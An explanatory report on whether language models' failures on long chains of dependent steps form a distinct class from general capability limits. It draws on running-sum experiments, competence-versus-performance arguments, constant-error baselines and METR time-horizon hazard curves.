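# Are reasoning-depth failures distinct from general capability limits?

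## What is reasoning depth?

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in a problem that must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. Language models often solve a shallow problem but fail on a deeper one built from the same kind of step. This is called a depth failure, whatever its cause.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that shows the pattern in a very bare form. The model receives a table of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Words then arrive one at a time, and after each word the model must reply with the running total so far. In their sample table *alarm* is worth 88, *coach* −31, *doubt* −64, *cable* −32 and *adult* 84. Suppose those five words arrive in that order and the model slips on the third. (The run below is invented; the values are theirs.)

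| Step | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Step correct? | Task still free of mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | yes | yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 57 | yes | yes |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −17 | no | no |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −49 | yes | no |
| 5 | adult | 84 | 45 | 35 | yes | no |

Every total from step 3 onwards is wrong by ten, but at steps 4 and 5 the model looked up the right value and added it correctly to its running total. Step accuracy is the share of steps done correctly, regardless of whether earlier steps were right, so this run scores four out of five. Task accuracy is the share of whole tasks completed without a mistake. This run would count as a success if the task had ended after step 1 or 2, and as a failure if it were any longer.

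Neither measure handles self-correction well. If the model had caught its slip at step 4 and written the correct total, −39, task accuracy would still count the run as a failure, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Step accuracy, read literally, would even count the correction as a second error, because subtracting 32 from −17 does not give −39.

The horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy, measured over many runs, falls below a set level, usually 50%. If 52 of 100 runs are still error-free after step 14 and 49 after step 15, the horizon length is 15.

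### Language models, context and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes by doing this repeatedly, adding each new token to the input for the next prediction. That input is the model's context. In the running-sum task, the context holds the instructions, the table, the words so far and the model's own earlier replies, so it already includes the mistaken −17 when the model receives *cable*.

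A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, for instance "57 − 64 = −7". A model does a fixed number of rounds of computation for each token, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete if it has to answer at once. It gets more rounds by writing down a partial result and taking it back in as input. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) attributes the benefit of chain of thought to this extra serial computation.

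Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models whose training leads them to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training is usually reinforcement learning, which *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) outlines. The model gets a question and writes intermediate text, then an answer. A formal system checks the answer, and an update to the model makes correct answers more likely. The process typically doesn't score the intermediate text.

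### Five quantities that go by the name of depth

Researchers use "depth", "length" and "horizon" for at least five quantities that often rise together but don't have to. For example, a list of a thousand separate additions is long to read and answer, and would take a person an hour or more, but its reasoning depth is one because no addition uses the result of another.

Reasoning depth proper concerns **steps that depend on one another**. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally by representing the procedure that solves a problem as a graph, with a node for each value and arrows from the inputs of each operation to its result. The reasoning depth is the length of the longest path from an input to any node. The paper also defines average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, as a measure of how much work could be done at the same time.

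On this definition, depth depends on both the problem and the procedure used to solve it. Adding eight numbers from left to right gives a graph with 15 nodes (eight inputs and seven sums), a depth of 7 and an average parallelism of about 2.1. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, also gives 15 nodes, but the depth is 3 and the average parallelism is 5. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) avoids fixing a procedure by defining depth as the smallest number of operations that leads from the starting position to the goal. A model may take a longer route, so its reasoning chain can be longer than the problem's depth.

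The running-sum task has this ambiguity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that when all the words arrive at once, a model can in theory do the additions in parallel. To make the test harder to shortcut, they replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices to multiply, a problem that computer scientists generally believe cannot be solved in a fixed number of parallel rounds. They regard the turn-by-turn version as sequential because each word comes only after the previous reply. That is mostly fair, but the earlier words remain in the context, so a model could add up the whole list again at every turn.

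**Branches to search.** Some problems are hard because there are many possibilities to try, even if each attempt is short. *Think 360°* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes depth, the ability to follow a long chain of steps without contradiction, from width, the ability to explore and discard competing hypotheses and to backtrack. A long chain of thought can result from either following many steps or exploring many hypotheses.

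A test can lengthen the chain of reasoning while limiting branching. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked models whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. They allowed only one rule for each relation, so models never had to choose between rules or back out of a dead end. Even so, most of the models they tested fell to near chance beyond depth 10. They contrast this test with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which accuracy drops sharply once there are more than ten million possibilities. Width can matter a good deal too. In experiments by Dziri and colleagues, accuracy fell as average parallelism rose.

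*StyleBench* (2025) uses "reasoning depth" to mean the length, in tokens, of the intermediate sequence a model produces. This is easy to count, but it describes the problem only indirectly. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared output length with problem depth on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using the number of equations as a stand-in for depth. It found a weak positive relation. Average output rose from 558 tokens on problems with one equation to 839 on those with seven or more, and the rank correlation over 2,317 problems was 0.221.

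In a starker case, Palod and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to find routes through mazes by writing out the moves of a standard search algorithm. They then tested it on 100 grids with no walls, where finding a route is nearly trivial. It found a valid route in five, and on some grids it kept writing until it hit the limit of 32,000 tokens. This is weak evidence about commercial reasoning models, because the model was small and trained on one type of maze, but it shows that a long chain of thought does not always mean the problem is deep.

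Deeper problems usually take more words to state. In the Prolog test, the median input grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, and depth and input length had a correlation of 0.97. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues first fitted a statistical model to the results of four open models, nearly all of the decline in performance appeared to come from input length, with no significant effect of depth. They point out that this result means little because depth and input length are so closely correlated.

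They then built 50 programs of roughly equal size (a median of 2,604 tokens) and asked questions of different depths about each. With the input unchanged, average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to about 68% at depth 10. The longer input lowered accuracy by a comparable amount, since accuracy at depth 0 had been 99.1% on the original short programs. The redesign separates depth from input length, but not from the total amount of work. Most rules have about two conditions to satisfy, so a deeper question also has more facts to check.

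It is still unclear whether longer inputs hurt performance more on deep problems than on shallow ones. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) estimated that longer inputs lowered scores by 1.16 percentage points at low reasoning depth and 1.82 at high depth, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

**Time a human needs.** *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI system completes successfully half the time. Sinha and colleagues borrowed the 50% threshold for their similarly named horizon length, which counts steps instead of human time.

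METR tries to exclude work that takes long only because there is a lot of it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the work. But an expert can spend an hour on many things besides dependent steps. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times lower than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A model can therefore fail a two-minute task for reasons unrelated to depth.

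### Planning, execution and state tracking

Even when depth is clearly defined, a long task can require several abilities at once, including planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution, which is carrying them out. The running-sum task requires almost no planning because the words determine what to look up next, and the table removes any need for outside knowledge.

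Most puzzles mix the two. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. If the model gets the 400th move wrong, it could have had no sound plan, or it could have had one and lost its place. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported a collapse in accuracy on this and similar puzzles, and much of the dispute that followed concerns that ambiguity. The paper's puzzles also show why the size of a problem is a poor guide to its depth. Adding a disc to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, whereas in Checker Jumping, where two rows of *n* checkers swap places, the minimum is (*n* + 1)² − 1, or 120 for ten a side.

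State tracking is keeping an exact record of a situation as successive operations change it. In the running sum, the state is one number, and in the Tower of Hanoi, it is the position of every disc. Guo and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks of this kind, where only one state is correct and any departure from it is a failure. Summarising a document doesn't qualify, because many different summaries are acceptable. To isolate state tracking, Sinha and colleagues split their task into separate versions. One requires only looking up a value in the table, and another requires only adding two new numbers. A third supplies the numbers directly but requires a running total, so it is the only one of the three that involves state tracking.

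### Four rival explanations

Researchers have not agreed on a list of explanations for depth failures. Most proposals can be grouped, for convenience, into four kinds, and more than one may be true of the same model. The slip at step 3 is consistent with all four.

The first is that depth failures are a distinct kind of failure, with a cause that takes effect as the chain of dependent steps grows. Guo and colleagues propose a version of this in which attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of its context, recovers the current state less accurately as the chain lengthens, so each step is more likely to go wrong than the last.

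Another possible explanation is a general lack of ability. Scores on many different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, and general ability is the factor they share. A model with less of it would make more mistakes on every kind of task, and a deep problem would just be a harder problem. On this view, the model that wrote −17 has no separate fault and needs to be better overall.

The failure may instead be a known robustness problem that appears on long tasks. In the narrow sense, a robustness failure is an inconsistent result under changes that leave the task the same, such as different wording in the table. In the wide sense, it also includes failure on inputs unlike the training data, which deeper problems often are. Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that models solve multi-step problems largely by matching parts of them to parts seen in training. After extra training on problems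 up to a certain size, GPT-3 was nearly perfect within that range and failed beyond it.

Finally, a model may fail a test because of an auxiliary factor, which is a cause of failure outside the ability being tested, such as too little room to write the answer. In the Prolog experiments of Al-Negheimish and colleagues, the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before giving any answer, even at depth 10, where the typical input was only about 2,500 tokens. Scoring rules can also cause failures. Sinha and colleagues asked for a bare number and marked one model wrong when it wrote "39 + 51 = 90".

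## What would make depth failures a class of their own?

A model marked wrong for answering "39 + 51 = 90" instead of "90" can evidently add. If all depth failures were like this, better tests would eliminate them and they would not form a separate class. So before asking whether depth failures are special, it helps to have a way to tell whether a model lacks an ability or the test failed to bring it out.

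### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected it. One of his examples is close to a depth failure in humans. English speakers have no trouble with "the dog barked", but they may stumble over "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know all the grammar in the longer sentence, but it has clauses inside clauses, and they run short of working memory before they reach the last verb. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin fails because they don't know the language.

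A failure caused by a constraint can look the same as one caused by a missing ability. To tell them apart, researchers remove the suspected constraint and test again. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did have expectations about falling. The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so a research team taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone considers a difference that remains after this kind of accommodation more likely to be a deep one.

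Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. To avoid the objection that only humans have "knowledge", they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly because of nerves despite knowing the material. In their view, researchers readily suspect a language model of succeeding without competence, but seldom consider that it may have failed despite having it.

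### Three auxiliary factors

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish at least three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. One is a task demand, something extra that a test requires. Hu and Levy (2023) studied a simple example in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test whether a model has learned that "the keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also ask the model which word is likely to come next, but then the model has to make a judgement about language and report it. In experiments on six models of the time, the direct measurements generally did as well as the questions or better, so a wrong answer to the question was poor evidence that the model lacked the grammar.

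Task demands can produce an apparent depth failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people were better than language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment.

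Another auxiliary factor is a limit on computation at test time. A student may fail to solve a problem in their head and succeed with pen and paper, and a chain of thought gives a language model something similar. But a chain of thought also requires the model to put its reasoning into words. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, shows the effect of computation more cleanly because it can repeat a round of internal computation many times without writing anything. In one test item, somebody making lamps out of glow sticks and mason jars has to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model prefers "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more, with only the amount of computation changed.

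The remaining kind is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks formed a general circuit for addition but still did badly on new sums, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it. Performance improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

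Millière and Rathkopf call a factor auxiliary if it causes a failure but is not among the parts and operations that explain the model's successes. A failure that starts in those parts or operations counts against the model's competence. Suppose a model in the running-sum task hits an output cap after 900 words. The cap is auxiliary because it played no role in the model's correct totals at the start. But if the model's attention picks up the wrong earlier total, the fault lies in an operation that made the short runs succeed.

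Listeners use working memory to understand short sentences too. Read strictly, then, this causal test implies that a listener who loses track of the dog, the cat and Ross has failed in a part that explains success, yet Firestone treats the same memory limit as superficial. The disagreement matters because many supposed depth failures occur when a resource that is sufficient for shallow problems runs out on deep ones.

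Whether a failure shows that a model lacks an ability can depend on what that ability is taken to include, as a dispute about letter puzzles shows. Language models did well on analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that performance dropped, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether counting was part of the ability under test. The same question arises about keeping a running total.

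### What it is to have a capability

"Ideal conditions" still needs a definition. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each output token. On their account, a model counts as trying to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the output is right.

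They suggest a behavioural check for this. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and changing "+" to "plus" should not. A model prompted to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right, but it will also output 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

To evaluate a model in this way, a researcher asks it many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that were not attempts, and looks for a set of conditions under which the remaining answers are reliably correct. In the running-sum task, the researcher would discard a reply that the list is too long, but would probably keep the mistaken −17, because a different value for *doubt* would have produced a different total. A model that attempts only easy questions will look reliable by this method, so Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about areas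 where a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

A single failure is also weak evidence of what a model can do, because models are not fully reliable. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. It says a model might fail an isolated item because of unstable generation, ambiguous wording or errors in reading the answer.

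Distinguishing depth failures from general capability limits first requires defining what counts as doing the task. "Keeping a running total" is an incomplete definition unless it specifies how many numbers the total covers. Without that, adding five numbers and adding five hundred could count as one capability or two.

### Six tests

Researchers have no agreed set of tests for whether depth failures are distinct, so the grouping of six below is this report's own. Some come from experiments on depth, and others are adapted from general arguments about competence and measurement.

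1. The model can do each step alone. If it can't look up a value or add two numbers, its failure on a list of fifty needs no explanation in terms of depth. If it can, ignorance of the step is no longer a candidate. The separate look-up and addition tasks of Sinha and colleagues serve this purpose. The trouble is that "can" conceals a number. A model that gets a step right 99 times in 100 passes by most standards, but it will still slip about once in every hundred steps. A step in isolation may also be easier than the same step in mid-chain, where the model first has to find the current total among everything it has written.

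2. Accuracy falls faster than the constant-error baseline. This baseline is the decline in task accuracy one would expect if every step had the same independent chance of error and the model never repaired a mistake. With steps that are 99% reliable, about 37% of hundred-step tasks would be free of mistakes. A steeper fall suggests that later steps go wrong more often than earlier ones, as the account of attention by Guo and colleagues implies. But later steps may be harder for duller reasons, such as larger numbers. The test can also miss a real effect. If a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, models keep succeeding on the easy ones at great length, and the average curve flattens even if errors become more frequent within each problem.

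3. The failure persists when output room, context length and familiarity stay fixed. This is the reasoning behind the sign-language experiment with Nim. Al-Negheimish and colleagues applied part of it when they asked questions of different depths about programs of roughly equal size. It is hard to hold everything fixed at once, because a deeper problem usually needs more written working, which lengthens the context. Familiarity is harder still to control when the training data is private. Even a failure that survives all three controls might come from some other auxiliary factor that nobody has thought of.

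4. The failure has its own mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside the model the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor is responsible, and Guo and colleagues offer attention as a candidate mechanism for depth failures. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, separates finding information in a model from showing that the model uses it. For the running sum, a researcher could train a small classifier to read the current total from the model's internal activity. The stronger evidence would come from altering that activity and seeing whether the next answer moved to match. Such work needs access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so most of it concerns small models and narrow tasks. The mechanism might also turn out not to be specific to depth. If the same weakness in attention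 makes a model miss facts in long documents, depth failures share a cause with failures that involve no chain of steps.

5. The failure has its own remedy. If some change repairs long chains and leaves a model's other weaknesses as they were, the other weaknesses probably have different causes. Millière and Rathkopf use a related argument when they say that a longer chain of thought can reveal an ability that was already there. However, a remedy may supply an ability instead of revealing one. A model that passes its sums to a calculator has not shown that it can add. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear in a system with a harness, the software that wraps around the model and controls how it is called. A remedy can also be too general to identify a cause, since extra computation helps with many kinds of hard problem.

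6. The failure varies between models of equal general ability. Suppose two models have the same average score over many benchmarks, but one can keep a running total for 200 words and the other for only 20. Their general ability doesn't explain the gap. This is a use of what psychologists call divergent validity, the requirement that a measure of one ability be distinct from measures of others. Harding and Sharadin discuss it as a requirement on tests of models in general, not of depth in particular. The result depends on which benchmarks go into the average. If many of them contain long problems, matching models on their average score also partly matches them on depth. And any two models will differ at something, perhaps chess or French spelling, because of their training data. To count as evidence about depth, the gap would have to recur across deep tasks that have little else in common.

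The tests cover more than one sense of "distinct". If long chains failed through a mechanism of their own, but every gain in general ability also weakened that mechanism, depth failures would pass the fourth test and fail the sixth. Someone choosing between models would then learn nothing from a depth score beyond what they knew from the overall score, but an engineer trying to repair a model would still want to know about the mechanism.

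### Where an existing taxonomy would put them

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), sorts failures by type of reasoning and by type of failure. The reasoning can be embodied (dependent on interaction with the physical world), informal or formal. There are three types of failure, and depth is not one of them. Fundamental failures usually come from a model's architecture and affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in a particular domain where people expect the model to be competent. Robustness issues occur when a model seems adequate but gives inconsistent results after minor changes.

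One failure can fall under two of these headings. Song and colleagues classify failures caused by limited working memory as fundamental, and add that they often show up as robustness problems. They say much the same about cognitive biases. For example, reordering the information a model receives can change its answer, which the survey traces partly to causal masking, a feature of the architecture that lets each token draw only on earlier ones. They classify failures to work out what other people believe as application-specific, and say that these also often result in robustness problems.

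The headings overlap because they describe different things. "Fundamental" mostly refers to the source of a failure, "application-specific" to where it occurs, and "robustness" to how it looks in a test. Suppose the model in the running-sum task loses the total because of the way attention works, and loses it at a different word when someone reorders the table. That failure is both fundamental and a robustness issue. So depth failures could be inconsistent in this way and still have a cause of their own.

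### Is it just a lack of ability?

A sceptic could object that the distinction is unnecessary, because a model that fails at fifty-step sums lacks the ability to do them, and "depth failure" is only another description of that fact. Some definitions of capability make this objection true. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a task within a computing budget. A task is within the model's capability if this probability is above a threshold for reliable success, and effectively out of reach if it is close to zero. On this definition, a model with almost no chance of completing a fifty-step sum is not capable of it.

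The objection can also take the form of an inference. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor may reasonably suspect that the student memorised the answers. By the same reasoning, a model that can add should be able to add wherever addition is all a task requires. If it fails on long lists, we should be less confident that it can add at all.

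The usual reply is that an ability should be judged by performance under ideal conditions. An accountant who makes one slip in a column of 400 figures can still add. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a failure is evidence of a missing ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. For instance, language models have often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so the problem is closer to one of perception than of reasoning.

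Defining capability by the probability of success also groups together models that need different fixes. One model may fail a fifty-step sum because it can't handle negative numbers, and another because it misreads its own earlier totals. Both have almost no chance of success, but practice with negative numbers would help only the first. The sceptic who keeps this definition still has to explain why the two models respond differently to the same practice.

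A good reply is that somebody has to choose the ideal conditions. If they include a fresh prompt for every addition, a program that stores the total and a check after each step, then any model that reliably adds two numbers can add five million of them. If they allow only an immediate answer, hardly any model can do deep reasoning. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its conditions as largely conventional. They suggest treating whatever stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model, and very complex scaffolding as creating a new model. This rules out some of the most generous choices, because an elaborate system's success no longer counts as the original model's, but it doesn't settle how much written working is fair to allow.

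The comparison with human memory is also weaker for reasoning models. We excuse a student who fails a sum in their head if they can do it on paper. A reasoning model that writes down every total already has the equivalent of paper. If it still loses its place, anyone defending its competence has to attribute the failure to some other constraint.

A model that has mastered an algorithm only for short inputs may not have mastered it at all. Millière and Rathkopf tie competence to generality. On their view, a model with a giant look-up table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases. A procedure that works for up to fifteen numbers and no further lies somewhere between such a table and a general algorithm. It might be a general algorithm that something disrupts on longer lists, or a set of shortcuts that only covers short ones. Better conditions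 could restore a disrupted algorithm but would do little for shortcuts. GPT-3's failure beyond its training range, in the experiment by Dziri and colleagues, looks more like shortcuts.

Task accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, because both produce success on short lists and failure on long ones. The errors may be more informative. In the invented run of the running-sum task, the model makes one mistake and the steps after it are sound, as one would expect from a general procedure that occasionally goes wrong. If the model had been relying on shortcuts that no longer applied, its later totals would be less likely to follow from the earlier ones.

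## Could a constant rate of error explain the decline?

A model that follows a sound general procedure but makes occasional errors will fail more often on longer tasks, even if it has no special weakness at depth. A researcher can calculate the decline that a constant error rate would produce and compare it with the model's results.

Under the constant-error baseline, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is therefore *p*ᵗ. The horizon length at a success level *s* is the value of *t* at which *p*ᵗ = *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). The 50% horizon is about 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and about 693 steps when *p* = 0.999.

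The better of these two models scores less than one percentage point higher on a single-step test, but it can complete ten times as many steps before its chance of an error-free run falls to 50%. When errors are rare, this number of steps, the 50% horizon, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Progress that seems to be slowing on short tasks may therefore still be rapid on long ones, and this apparent slowdown is the illusion in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues.

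If the baseline described real models, depth failures would need no separate explanation. A researcher could measure step accuracy on short runs and use it to predict the results on long ones, and a model could improve on deep problems only by improving on single steps.

### How a steady error rate can look like a cliff

Researchers often plot puzzle results against the size of the puzzle, which can make a gradual decline look abrupt. For a model that follows the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, the baseline gives these results:

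| Discs | Moves | Chance of a solution with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model is exactly as reliable on each move at twelve discs as at seven. But each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success, so 0.60 falls to 0.36 and then to 0.13. The same model would look much more reliable on Checker Jumping, where its chance of completing the 120 moves for ten checkers a side would be 0.89.

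The explanation also depends on all-or-nothing scoring, which treats a solution with one wrong move in 1,023 the same as gibberish. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this point in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), when researchers were debating why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On a fifty-step task, three models with step accuracies of 90%, 99% and 99.9% have task accuracies of 0.5%, 61% and 95%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly between the first model and the second. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how far they were from the correct string, much of the apparent jump became a steady improvement. They compared models of different sizes on the same task, but the same formula applies when one model attempts tasks of different lengths.

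A steep fall therefore doesn't need a sudden cause, though a model that lost its method at ten discs would also produce one. A constant error rate limits how steep the fall can be. At a constant error rate, a model that solves seven discs 88% of the time should solve ten discs about 36% of the time, and the chance that it would fail 25 attempts in a row at ten discs is less than one in 60,000. That many failures in a row would be strong evidence against a constant error rate.

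However, the comparison depends on an accurate measurement at seven discs, because a small error there grows into a large error in the prediction for ten. If the true success rate at seven discs were 70%, the baseline would predict a 6% success rate at ten, and 25 straight failures would happen about a quarter of the time.

### From steps to human time

Steps are easy to count in a puzzle but not in practical work. For example, an agent, which is a language model set up to act repeatedly with tools such as a code editor, may fix a bug by reading files, running tests and abandoning its first idea. Two successful attempts may have few steps in common. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person takes to complete it.

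Its original suite had 170 tasks, which take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One task is to pick out the shell script in a list of four file names, which takes about three seconds. Another is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits the results with this curve:

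success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and β controls how steeply success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Statisticians call the curve log-logistic. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

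Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. It comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Ord suggested that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time, where the hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment among cases that have not yet failed. The agent's chance of success then halves with every additional *h* minutes, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. This is the constant-error baseline with minutes in place of steps.

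The idea would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. On Ord's account, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He judged that the constant-hazard curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter, but he left a formal comparison to others.

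Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one means failing the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The fit is weak evidence about recovery, because a model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and fixes nine in ten of them in time has the same success curve as a model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and fixes none. Both have a 50% horizon of about 693 steps. Better recovery could therefore lengthen an agent's 50% horizon without changing the shape of its curve. When METR's researchers sorted a sample of failed runs by cause, they found that a version of GPT-4 had kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31 runs, while the later model o1 had done so in only 2 of 32.

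### Does the hazard fall as an agent works?

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard is constant by fitting a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. The Weibull has an extra number, called the shape. If the shape is 1, the hazard is constant. If it is below 1, the hazard falls over time, as in a batch of appliances where the faulty ones break early. If it is above 1, the hazard rises, as with parts that wear out.

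Every model had a shape below 1. Leading models fell between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human professionals were at about 0.37. Hamilton suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas AI models keep failing at a higher background rate. He also warned that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for older models that fail almost immediately.

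Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls over the course of a task. A distinct depth failure of the kind Guo and colleagues describe should make each step more likely to go wrong than the last, so the hazard should rise. If Ord is right, depth failures would be hard to defend as a separate class, at least for agents.

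The choice of curve is uncertain. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven language models and METR's log-logistic for another seven. METR (2026) later compared a wider range of curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The best was a log-logistic curve with the same steepness for every model, while the Weibull and METR's usual curve did about equally well. The two differ mainly at the extremes. Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length the log-logistic gives.

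More tasks could in principle settle that question, but METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Why horizon curves cannot settle the matter

A more basic problem is that even a perfect curve would compare different tasks at different lengths, rather than follow an agent through a single task.

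Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a hazard of 0.1 an hour, and half are hard, with a hazard of 1.0 an hour. The agent's hazard is constant on every task. Yet a researcher who can't tell the two kinds apart will see a falling one:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
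| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 5 hours | 61% | 1% | 31% | 0.11 |

Among very short tasks, the hard ones cause most of the failures. By five hours, the agent fails almost all the hard tasks, so its successes come almost entirely from easy ones. Making the tasks even longer therefore mostly reduces success on easy tasks, and the apparent hazard settles towards 0.1 even though the agent has not become more careful.

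Demographers have known about this effect for decades. It arises in populations because the frailest members tend to die first. Ord himself warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging over easier and harder tasks would make the hazard appear to fall.

In the November 2026 preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao shows that any log-logistic horizon curve with steepness β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. More generally, suppose the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape *k*, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with steepness β then rules out every *k* below β and no *k* above it. With β = 0.8, the hazard within tasks could be falling (*k* between 0.8 and 1), constant (*k* = 1) or rising (*k* above 1), and the curve would be the same.

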